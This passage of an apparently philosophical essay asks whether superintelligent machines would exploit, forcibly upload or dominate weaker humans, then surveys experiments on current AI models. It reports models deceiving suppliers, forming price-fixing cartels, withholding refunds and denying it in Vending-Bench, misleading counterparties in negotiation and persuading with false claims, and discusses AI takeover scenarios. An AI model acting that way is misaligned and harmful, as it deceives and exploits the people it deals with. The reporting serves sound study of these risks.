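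The first figure is correct if well-being rises in proportion to resources. The second depends on how rich the world becomes and how much people gain from extra wealth. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses, so 0.01 per cent of its output would be about two billion times our present supply. If every tenfold increase in energy did people the same amount of good, keeping the whole Sun would provide about 13 such increases and the split about nine, so the split would be about 70 per cent as good. But it is hard to think how anyone would use the extra energy, and if people stop gaining much after the first few increases, 90 per cent is a reasonable guess.

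The split would leave humans much worse off in the early period, when machines can use only the resources on Earth. By the earlier estimate, growing food for eight billion people takes about one part in 2,000 of the sunlight that reaches the planet. One part in 10,000 would feed only a fifth of them, so most people would starve.

Even later, a machine that was certain of utilitarianism would have no reason to give up its 0.01 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom recommend the split partly as a hedge against moral error. Suppose a machine scores every moral view from 0 to 1 and thinks there is a small chance, *r*, that human flourishing is what matters. By choosing the split over taking everything, it gains 0.9 if that view is right and loses 0.0001 if it is wrong. The split is better if

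0.9 × *r* > 0.0001 × (1 − *r*),

which is true if *r* is more than about one in 9,000. This assumes that the two views' scores are comparable, which is disputable, but the machine would need only very slight doubts to leave people comfortable.

The arrangement would also have to last when digital minds vastly outnumbered people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it. They compare biological humans to other minorities we think it right to support at some expense, such as elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They admit it may be wrong to design minds to agree with us, just as many people think it would be wrong to genetically engineer obedient children. But a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral choice.

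### Forced uploading for the common good

A machine that wanted Ruth's resources for a thousand other minds might think it could upload her instead of killing her, and her upload could be one of the thousand. Agar considers a case like this in *Humanity's End*. As *Citizen Cyborg* explains, he starts from consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall results. Peter Singer, a leading consequentialist known for defending animals, accepts that some animal experiments may be justified if their benefits outweigh the harm. Agar combines this reasoning with Kurzweil's prediction that intelligence will spread through the universe and turn all matter and energy into a means of thinking. That matter would include human bodies, so a consequentialist machine might upload people by force.

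Kurzweil expects intelligence to fill the universe, but a consequentialist would also have to believe that this was good to have a reason to sacrifice humans for it. The material in human bodies would add very little, and more would be gained from the food, land and energy that people no longer needed. A scan that left Ruth alive would free none of these resources, so the machine would have to destroy her brain or stop feeding her afterwards.

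Whether uploading kills Ruth depends on whether the upload is conscious and whether it is her. Agar thinks we might be unable to test whether it is conscious. If surgeons replaced the part of your brain that does multiplication with a chip, you would still be aware of the answer, but you might not notice whether the calculation had involved any conscious thought. Asking uploads wouldn't help, because an unconscious upload would insist just as sincerely that it was conscious. Agar adds that a mind running a million times faster than ours might have no conscious thoughts at all, since the fastest processes in our brains, such as those that guide a hand to a ball, are unconscious.

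This uncertainty supports Ruth's decision to refuse, as in Searle's Wager, but it might not stop the machine. The machine would be adding up the lives of many minds, each of which might value its life as much as she values hers. If it could support either Ruth's body or a thousand uploads, it would expect to do more good by uploading her as long as the chance that uploads are conscious was greater than one in a thousand. It might not even share this uncertainty, since a machine that sincerely believed it was conscious would probably believe that uploads were too.

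Uncertainty about whether uploads are conscious should matter more to a machine that cares about avoiding the worst outcomes. If Searle is right, every upload fails for the same reason, so a machine that had uploaded everyone would have turned the universe into computers with no conscious experience. Leaving some people in their bodies would protect against this, and it would take almost none of the machines' resources once they could use those beyond Earth.

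Rights are a stronger objection to sacrificing humans. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means to other people's ends. A machine that destroyed Ruth's body to free its resources for other minds would be treating her that way. Even if it said it was uploading her for her own sake, so that she could live longer and think better, it would still be overriding her ability to decide for herself, which on Buchanan's view gives her the status of a person. The upload's gratitude would not justify this, because an unconscious copy would also say it was grateful.

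Most people who believe in such rights allow exceptions in emergencies. A machine might face an emergency if there were too little energy to keep everyone alive and uploading some people would save the rest. But filling the universe with more thought is an opportunity, not an emergency, and opportunities do not justify sacrificing one person for others of equal status. To justify overriding Ruth's rights, the machine would have to reject rights altogether or show that it had higher status than she did.

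The consequentialist case for forced uploading is therefore weak unless consequentialism is true and the machine has good reason to think that uploads are conscious. If both conditions held, uploading Ruth by force could be a justified sacrifice, or even a benefit to her. Otherwise it would be a serious wrong, though not necessarily exploitation, since the machine might gain nothing. It would become exploitation if the upload was conscious and the machine put it to work for the machine's own profit.

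## Would superintelligent machines care about people weaker than themselves?

The moral arguments about sacrificing Ruth matter only if the machine acts on moral conclusions. Agar's claim that machines may see no value in liberal arrangements doesn't imply that they would fail to understand them. A superintelligent machine would know exactly what a right to refuse is. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing this would lead it to respect that right.

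### Understanding rights without respecting them

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that superintelligent machines might not care about people weaker than themselves, because almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. For example, a superintelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, for example, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

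Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine with that skill could explain Rawls to a seminar, predict which of its plans Ruth would call unjust, and then hide those plans from her.

The thesis fits Hume's view that a belief, such as that theft is wrong, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them. A machine might still have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might plan superbly without ever forming them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. Parfit thought this man irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning how to move his worst pains to Tuesdays.

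Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. One version of his test is whether everybody could act as you propose to act. Stealing fails this test, and *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* (2019) explains why in a note: if everybody stole, there would be no property to begin with. A machine that applied the test to Ruth's river might leave it alone. But it might describe its plan more narrowly, as taking from owners who can never take anything back. Every machine could do that without ending property among machines. Kantians have answers to such convenient descriptions, but those answers rely on a kind of reason that goes beyond skill at planning.

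Chalmers argued in 2010 that if Kant was right, and if intelligence and rationality go together, a rapid growth in machine intelligence should bring a rapid growth in machine morality, and the machines would presumably be benign. He leaned towards Hume's view but said he could not be certain. He also noted that if Kant was right, builders could not count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to keep the values they gave it, because it would reject any it found irrational.

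Moral reasoning has only a weak influence on how humans treat weaker creatures. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed American academics and found that about 60 per cent of ethicists thought it was bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with about 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet the ethicists were only slightly less likely than those professors to have eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal. The comparison with machines is loose, because they might not share our temptations, but it counts against the idea that reasoning well is enough to make them care about weaker people.

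The philosopher Steve Petersen challenged Bostrom more directly in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017). Programmers could specify a simple goal in advance, such as counting sand, but a machine would have to learn a complicated one, such as governing a country well. It would then have to reason about which goals to pursue as well as how to achieve them. Petersen thinks a superintelligence would notice that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, so its reasoning might come to include everybody's goals.

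Bostrom's paper suggests a reply. He says it may make more sense to tell software minds apart by their final goals than by their bodies when they can copy themselves and swap memories. A machine that thought of itself this way might treat every copy that shared its goals as itself, but it would have no such reason to include Ruth, whose goals are different. Petersen's argument also does not apply to machines with simple goals, which Bostrom expects to be easier to build than machines with human-like ones.

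Even if all superintelligent machines reasoned their way to the same values, those values might not favour us. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) criticises people who assume Hume was right because that seems the more cautious assumption. Machines designed to be friendly might discover a higher purpose in which humans do not matter, and set us aside with regret. This objection is aimed at Bostrom's side of the debate, but he could accept most of it, since it gives another reason not to rely on the machines' intelligence to protect Ruth.

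The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't establish how likely an indifferent one is. That depends on where the machine's goals come from. An upload would start with human motives, though Bostrom warns that copying or enhancement could corrupt them. Chalmers adds that even a faithful copy might come to value uploads more than biological humans, because its ordinary wish to survive would now apply to a different kind of body. An AI built from scratch gets its goals from its designers and its training.

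Bostrom also gives a reason to doubt Agar's fear that enhancement would remove our attachment to our ideals. An agent usually has reason to protect its final goals from change, because a later self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. A machine that began by respecting Ruth's refusal for its own sake would therefore try to keep respecting it. For the same reason, a machine that began indifferent to her refusal would tend to stay indifferent.

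### How little kindness would be enough?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a machine wholly indifferent to humans would destroy them, because it could use the energy in forests and human bodies as well as in sunlight, and because surviving humans might build a rival superintelligence. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that so little is at stake for the machine that humanity's survival depends on whether its indifference is complete.

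Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase a machine's eventual resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. The main loss from sparing people would come from delay, because a machine that kept Earth habitable would have to expand its industry more slowly. He puts the delay nearer to a month than a year. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also puts the delay at probably less than a month, and the loss at well under a billionth of long-run resources. If a machine expected to use what it gathered for a billion years, starting a month late would lose it about one part in 12 billion of that time.

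Let *k* be the largest fraction of its resources that a machine would give up so that humans could live, and let *c* be the fraction that sparing them would cost. The machine spares them if

*k* > *c*.

With *c* at a billionth, *k* can be almost zero. A trillionth of what the world produces in a year is about $100, and Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that on things they care little about, including respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist. The sunlight calculation showed only that sparing humans would take few resources. Christiano adds that a mind with many different preferences is quite likely to have one that would lead it to give up those resources.

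Christiano's evidence is that humans, the only highly intelligent species we know, devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of creatures too weak to demand anything. Companies also train AI systems to imitate and please people, which might produce some kindness. Yudkowsky thinks that human kindness came from a long series of accidents that machine training is very unlikely to repeat. Christiano answers that if ten different accidents each made humans a little kinder, there are probably many ways for a mind to become kind. One species is a small sample, but Christiano needs only to show that nobody can be confident that *k* is zero, and he does. He concedes that kindness would eventually disappear if training kept penalising it after a machine had become intelligent.

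Sparing people takes so few resources only if the machine is secure and under no time pressure. If two rival machines start with the same number of factories and each doubles its total every month, one that pauses for a month to keep Earth habitable will have half as many as the other. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, and he puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent.

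Sparing people also means giving up more when a machine has something substantial to gain from them. A trace of concern would stop it from killing Ruth to gain a billionth of its resources, but in the early period her river might be worth much more to it than that. Most people care slightly about cows but still eat them. Slight concern therefore protects people best in the later period, when machines would have little to gain by exploiting them.

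### Kindness that ignores what people want

A machine might also care about people without caring about their freedom. Soares says he might spend $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if he could instead spend it helping them become wiser creatures that understood friendship. For Ruth, the equivalent would be forced uploading. A machine that cared about human minds but not human bodies could scan everyone and store the results, which would take far fewer resources than maintaining farms and a breathable atmosphere. Soares thinks a machine might plausibly keep people's brain states, and notes that most people would call this death.

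Giving people what they ask for could go wrong too. Soares notes that many teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit themselves to one forever if they could. Chalmers warned that a machine with the goal of fulfilling our values might do so by changing them. A machine that aimed to satisfy Ruth could alter her until she was glad to upload.

Christiano replies that ordinary kindness normally leads us to try something else if the creatures we are trying to help hate what we are doing. He adds that we do not need a complete theory of their good to see that they would rather not be murdered. Soares became somewhat more willing to believe that a machine with random goals would keep humans alive, but he expected it to warp them in some direction it preferred.

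Christiano describes fairly well how decent people treat other adults. But we consult children less and don't consult cats at all, and many loving owners have their cats neutered. A kind machine would respect Ruth's refusal only if it saw her as someone whose refusal counts, and kindness alone does not guarantee that it would see her that way.

Other slight preferences could also outweigh slight kindness. Since the machine has so little to gain either way, a faint dislike of humans could decide what it does as easily as a faint liking. Christiano mentions machines that want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, and machines so impatient that even a short delay matters to them. Soares worries that a machine would kill people to stop them from building a rival. One commenter on his post replied that machines could easily provide several superintelligent police officers for every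 human. That would keep everyone alive, but people could not do anything the machines had decided to prevent.

### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that this would be a disaster no matter how kind the computers were, because it would make us their slaves.

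He relies on Philip Pettit's version of republicanism, a political philosophy. On the more familiar "negative" idea of liberty, a person is free to do something as long as nobody stops her. Republicans think this is too weak, because it would count a slave as free if his master were so fond of him that he never gave him an order. The slave does as he likes all his life, but only because his master lets him. Pettit says that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to take account of the other person's interests as she sees them.

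This definition lets republicans accept government. A tax interferes with people's choices, but it need not dominate them if they can challenge it in public and remove the government that imposed it. Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test" of whether citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Ruth would fail this test with a machine that made her heart drug and answered to nobody. Sparrow expects people in her position to spend their lives guessing what the machine wants and trying not to annoy it. They would also find it hard to make plans, because any plan might displease it.

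Sparrow considers whether a friendly machine could avoid dominating us by asking what we wanted and doing only that. He thinks this would fail because citizens' final check on a government is their ability to overthrow it, and we could not make the machine listen again if it stopped.

The philosopher Morgan Luck answers Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) by applying the same reasoning to God. God could interfere in anything we do, and nobody could overthrow him. If domination is always a reason to wish the dominating power did not exist, we should hope there is no God, even a perfectly good one. Anyone who would welcome such a God must reject some step in Sparrow's argument.

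Some people hope there is no God, partly for this reason, so Luck's comparison will not persuade everybody. It also works best for a being that is good by definition, and no company can promise that its product will be good. In *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) describe Luck as holding that being "rightly dominated" by a benevolent machine may be a good thing, if it allows us as much freedom as we need. They call this approach highly problematic if we understand how the machine works, and worse if we do not. Luck's comparison does show that a person can admit that a power would dominate her and still think she would be better off with it.

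### Limits, consent and security

A constitution might limit what machines could do to people. Sparrow says that humans would be free only if the machine could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anything with such limits would count as an agent. Luck reasonably replies that most of us cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents.

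Sparrow's other objection is harder to answer. A machine with fixed motives would also have a fixed idea of our interests, and if that idea was wrong, nobody could correct it. On the republican view, limits on power protect freedom only if they give the people affected some control over that power. Dividing power between several machines, as constitutions divide it between branches of government, would give Ruth someone to appeal to. But, as with machine police, her rights would still depend on what the machines wanted.

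Humans might instead consent to machine rule. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), recommends that people hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect, after testing those systems well. In an interview with the research group Forethought, he discusses elected AI representatives and whether humans should be able to take back control.

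Consent would make such a handover more legitimate, but it wouldn't keep people free, just as someone who sells himself into slavery is still a slave. To stay free, people would need to be able to withdraw their consent without the machine being able to stop them, which is very hard to arrange with a superintelligence. A majority's consent would also bind people who had voted against it and children born later. A machine that can revise all its values on reflection, as Adelstein's can, could also stop respecting Ruth's refusal. A machine that could never revise its values would be safer for her, but it couldn't correct its moral mistakes.

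Some people would give up non-domination for security. Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, as saying that we want to be the family pet "and be taken care of all the time". The philosopher Matthew Kramer goes further and argues that unused power doesn't always make others less free. In *Liberty and Domination* (2008), he imagines a gentle giant who could rule his neighbours but dislikes the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant's existence doesn't make his neighbours less free, because there is almost no chance that he will interfere with them.

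Kramer's view seems right about a giant whose character is settled and well known. It would reassure Ruth only if she had good evidence about what the machine would want in 50 years, and Agar warns, in part, that nobody will have such evidence. Her security and her freedom would also depend on the same machine, so she could not rely on one to make up for losing the other. Still, a sick person with no other source of medicine might sensibly accept a master who was likely to stay kind. Sparrow admits that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become an AI's pet, though he says we should recognise the prospect as a threat.

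### Is refusing to upload still a free choice?

Chalmers saw four possible futures for humans in a world of superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He preferred integration, in which we become superintelligent ourselves, and thought this would probably mean giving up our biological brains in the long run. Inferiority seemed to him much worse than being the machines' peers, even if they valued our happiness above everything else. Many people who did not want to upload might do it to avoid inferiority.

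In the formula used earlier for Searle's Wager, uploading is the better bet if (1 − *p*) × *U* > *L*, where *p* is the risk of death, *U* the value of life as an upload and *L* the value of life without uploading. Suppose for one of these people *p* is 0.2, *U* is 100 and *L* is 90. Uploading has an expected value of 80 for her, which is less than 90, so she declines. A machine that wanted her to upload could change any of the three numbers.

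If the machine raised *U* to 120 by offering uploads a better life, uploading would be worth 96 and she would accept. She would have no complaint, since she could have kept the life she had. But if the machine lowered *L* to 70 by making her medicine scarce, she would upload to escape a life it had spoiled. That would be coercion if the machine did it on purpose. It would also be exploitation if the machine profited unfairly from the result, for example by getting her orchard cheaply once she no longer needed food.

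*L* might also fall without anybody intending it, if shops, hospitals and schools for biological humans closed as their customers uploaded. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. In her example, a woman stays in a desert city because she would die if she tried to leave. Her choice to stay is not voluntary, even though nobody is stopping her from leaving. By this standard, someone who uploaded because she could no longer get her medicine would not have uploaded voluntarily, whether or not a machine had planned the shortage.

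Dependence alone does not make a refusal involuntary. If Ruth declines because she thinks the upload would not be her, she is acting on her own reasons, however weak her position is afterwards. Uploading might not end her dependence either. A newly made upload would be far weaker than an established superintelligence, and whoever owned the computer could pause, copy or delete it. Republican political theorists would say that Ruth would be dominated whether or not she uploaded, so she could not become free by agreeing to it.

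A person deciding whether to upload would choose more freely if she had a guaranteed income and medical care that did not depend on the machines that stood to gain from her uploading. She would also be freer if the offer stayed open, because she could decline now and upload later. A destructive upload cannot be undone, so a deadline would put pressure on her even if the terms were generous.

The machine could also change Ruth's estimate of *p* without changing *U* or *L*. If it convinced her that the risk was only 5 per cent, uploading would be worth 95 and she would agree. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already threaten republican liberty, because they can influence people subconsciously and the people affected have little power over them. A superintelligent machine would probably be much better at influencing people. It might persuade Ruth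 by showing her good evidence that uploads are conscious, or by taking advantage of her loneliness after her friends had uploaded, and she might not be able to tell which it had done.

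## How do today's AI systems treat weaker parties?

Researchers can test how today's AI models treat people and other AI agents that are worse than the models at writing, bargaining or arguing, though nobody can test how a superintelligent machine would treat Ruth. Nearly all of these experiments use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Choosing between human and machine work

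People who do their own writing may already be at a disadvantage when a model compares it with AI-written text. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, seeing each pair twice with the order swapped. For comparison, 13 people made similar choices without knowing which descriptions were AI-written. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the item with the AI-written description.

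| | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Products** | 36 | 89 | 29 | 66 |
| **Papers** | 61 | 78 | 49 | 60 |
| **Films** | 58 | 70 | 57 | 56 |

For products, people chose the AI descriptions far less often than the models did, which suggests that the models did not prefer them simply for their quality. However, only six people judged each category, and they were research assistants rather than shoppers. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may choose differently.

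The models shared a taste for AI prose, whichever model had written it, and do not seem to have favoured their own. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices to check whether each model especially liked its own writing. Models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than their general tastes would predict, which could easily be chance. Favouritism of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data.

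A shared preference like this could disadvantage biological humans even if no machine set out to exclude them. They could avoid the problem by having an AI write for them, and Laurito and colleagues call the price of doing so a "gate tax". Without that help, Ruth would sell fewer apples, but the model making the choice would gain nothing from it, so this is not exploitation.

Job applicants face a similar problem. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing became common. The models preferred their own résumés to human ones 67 to 82 per cent of the time, according to the summary in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026). Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted.

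Pagan and colleagues then asked what happens if every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote 5,500 cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored them. Two small models, which can be run free on a laptop, did badly with every evaluator. When the evaluators saw only the letters, the most and least favoured models scored about one point apart on a ten-point scale. The differences were much smaller when the evaluators could also read the candidate's CV. In the worst pairing of models, about two strong candidates in 25 lost their places to weaker ones because of the model they had used.

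The effect of the CV suggests that style matters most when the evaluator knows little else. A superintelligent buyer could probably judge Ruth's apples without relying on her description, so this kind of bias is mainly a concern in the early period, when ordinary models make many of the decisions.

### Bargaining with a weaker agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle with one another over electronics, vehicles and property. They told the sellers to make as much profit as possible and the buyers to get the lowest price. To measure what a weak agent costs its user, they compared 39 deals that both strong and weak agents had completed. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more than a strong buyer did, and weak sellers earned 7 to 14 per cent less than a strong seller.

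Weak agents also made mistakes that a stronger one could profit from. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, although they had been told to keep it private unless necessary. Sellers then asked for more than the list price, and the buyers paid it. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to prices above its user's budget about 12 per cent of the time.

No real customers took part, so the experiment could not show whether the losers would have noticed. *Project Deal* (2026), from Claude's maker Anthropic, tested this with real people and belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic had 69 of its employees let Claude agents buy and sell for them. The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

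Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These are large differences for a market with a median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the fair midpoint, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they compared the results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred Opus's deals and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

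The participants were colleagues trading small items in a friendly market, and they might have paid more attention to the price if they had been trading a house. Still, the result suggests that complaints are an unreliable measure of exploitation. Ruth could lose a little on every sale to a better bargainer and still honestly say she had no complaints.

The stronger agents did not need to be ruthless to get better prices. Some participants had told their agents to negotiate hard, but Anthropic found that this made no statistically significant difference to what they paid or received, after adjusting for their higher asking prices. Getting a better price through skill is not necessarily exploitation, since the price might still be close to what a competitive market would set. But anyone who thinks it is unfair to use superior skill this way will consider it exploitation, even without malice.

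### Advantages that models fail to use

In other experiments, agents with an advantage made surprisingly little use of it. Suppose a seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2. A sale gives them $1 of gain to divide, and bargaining theory predicts that if only one side knows both limits, that side can get most of the gain. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested this with five models and ten groceries. The less-informed side got 58 to 70 per cent of the gain. It tended to open with an ambitious offer, and the better-informed side conceded.

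The better-informed agents tried to take advantage of the other side's ignorance but failed. A judge model rated their honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness), and they scored between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) likewise reports that agents could work out the other side's priorities but did not reliably get better deals as a result. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), some buyers were in a weak position because they lost more from delay than the sellers did. In theory they should have got 13 to 20 per cent of the gain, but they got about half. By contrast, less-informed agents in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) got worse deals or none at all, but the study ran each set-up only three times.

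This offers little reassurance. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximise profit, the agents got better deals and became less honest. When they trained buyers and sellers together, the sellers came out ahead, and the two sides' combined gains were smaller than those of untrained agents. Lack of skill, more than lack of inclination, seems to keep present models from exploiting an advantage, and a superintelligent machine would have the skill.

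### Running a business for profit

The most striking examples of bad conduct come from Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the model manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year. In another version, the Arena, several models run competing machines and can email and trade with one another.

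Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, made more money than its rivals, partly by cheating. According to Claude World, a site that follows Anthropic's models, it falsely told one supplier that it bought from nobody else and got a 40 per cent discount. In its review of the year, the model listed not paying refunds among its successes. Futurism reports that it also organised a price-fixing cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. When some competitors were desperate for stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup, like the rescuer who charges a stranded sailor a fortune for a tow.

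Nobody told the model to do any of these things. According to Blockchain.News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Breakthrough* (2026), its instructions were to maximise its bank balance, and it chose the methods itself. This is more worrying than cheating on orders, because the person giving the instructions may never think to forbid a particular trick. Cheating that the instructions don't reward would be more worrying still, but Vending-Bench did not test for it.

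*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8, a later model, had dropped all of these practices except price-fixing, which it did less often than earlier models. It also made less money. One model's results cannot show that honesty was the reason, but if honesty did reduce profits, companies would have a motive to train models to be less honest.

The improvement did not last. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the newer Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote and planned to turn a competitor into a customer who depended on it for stock, so that it could dictate his prices. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Vrousalis understands exploitation as domination for gain, and the plan for the competitor is a small example of this, although the competitor was simulated.

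Claude Opus 5 followed in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says the model invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored customers who were owed refunds. When it ran a business alone, it started with $500 and finished with a record average of about $11,182, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has behaved similarly. In a contest with Opus 5 and another model, it proposed a minimum price and then undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

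Such rapid changes between models are a reason not to treat any of these results as evidence of a stable value. Opus 4.8's restraint did not predict how Fable 5 would behave, and a different prompt might have changed either result. The customers were simulated, and a model trained on accounts of many business games might have treated this as another one. As TechRepublic notes, a simulation does not prove that the model would act the same way in a live business. Outside simulations, however, AI agents also exceeded their authorised scope in 2026 in ways that affected real organisations.

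The results show that a model trained to be helpful and honest can still deceive weaker parties when its instructions reward only profit, which supports Agar's pessimism. They also show that training can make this conduct better or worse within months. That is more hopeful, because it means that greater ability does not inevitably make models indifferent to weaker parties, at least over the range of ability that researchers have tested.

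### Persuading people

A machine that wanted Ruth's signature would have to persuade her, and AI systems already persuade people better than expert humans do, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human who tried to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again.

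The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with an unrelated chat, they moved people by about 8 points and the AI moved people by about 13. The AI was still more persuasive after 43 of the debaters had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place.

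The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had practised. Persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People mostly couldn't tell which persuaders had made things up.

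In the last experiment, the AI also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

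A waiting period of several months might therefore protect Ruth if one conversation had persuaded her to sell her orchard or upload, but it would protect her much less if the machine talked to her every day. Without a waiting period, she could sign a contract or upload that afternoon, before the conversation's effect faded.

The researchers told the AI to persuade, the participants had agreed to take part, and giving a few pence to a children's charity did them no harm. The study therefore tests ability, and it does not show that a model would choose to talk people into something against their interests. It does show that if a machine had such a motive, most people could not rely on winning the argument. The gap in persuasive ability might be much wider with a superintelligent machine, which could combine its speed with a detailed understanding of Ruth.

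### What developers ask of their models

Developers have written down how they want their models to behave, and some of this guidance bears directly on Agar's fear. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character that the company tries to give its models. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's choices, including ones it would not make, to act in ways that people from very different traditions could accept, and to honour existing institutions and ways of life. Anthropic compares Claude to a newcomer who should take care not to break or remake what it has inherited.

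A machine that followed these passages would accept Ruth's refusal to upload even if it thought she was making a mistake. That would protect her better than kindness alone. The passages nearly describe the liberal arrangements that Agar thought machines might not value.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users. It also says the company will not allow people to use its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Under these rules, a machine could give Ruth evidence that uploads are conscious but could not exploit her loneliness to get her orchard.

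These documents describe the companies' aims, and Anthropic admits in the constitution that its training methods are imperfect. Some of the experiments above suggest how far models fall short. The constitution asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side when it negotiates for someone else. Yet in the experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, two Claude models scored 1.0 to 1.1 for honesty when they had the better information. The three models from other companies scored slightly higher, at 1.1 to 1.3.

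The difference is small, and the judge was an OpenAI model that might have preferred the style of other OpenAI models. The constitution's honesty rules also cover only sincere statements, and a model might have thought it was playing a part. But the same excuse would apply to a machine negotiating with Ruth for a client, and she would still lose her money.

Reports of Opus 5's conduct on Vending-Bench appeared a few days after Anthropic announced a more favourable result. According to TechFeed, the company said in July that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both results could be accurate, because a model might be honest in most of the situations its developer tests and still lie when it would benefit and nobody is checking. An average over many situations would then be a poor guide to how it would treat Ruth, who most needs it to be honest when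 it could gain by cheating her.

Models may also have learned values that nobody wrote down. In *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas about whether to save one human or several animals. The models favoured the human more strongly than people did, but this preference disappeared when the humans and animals had the same cognitive capacity. The models seem to have ranked lives by mental ability more than by species.

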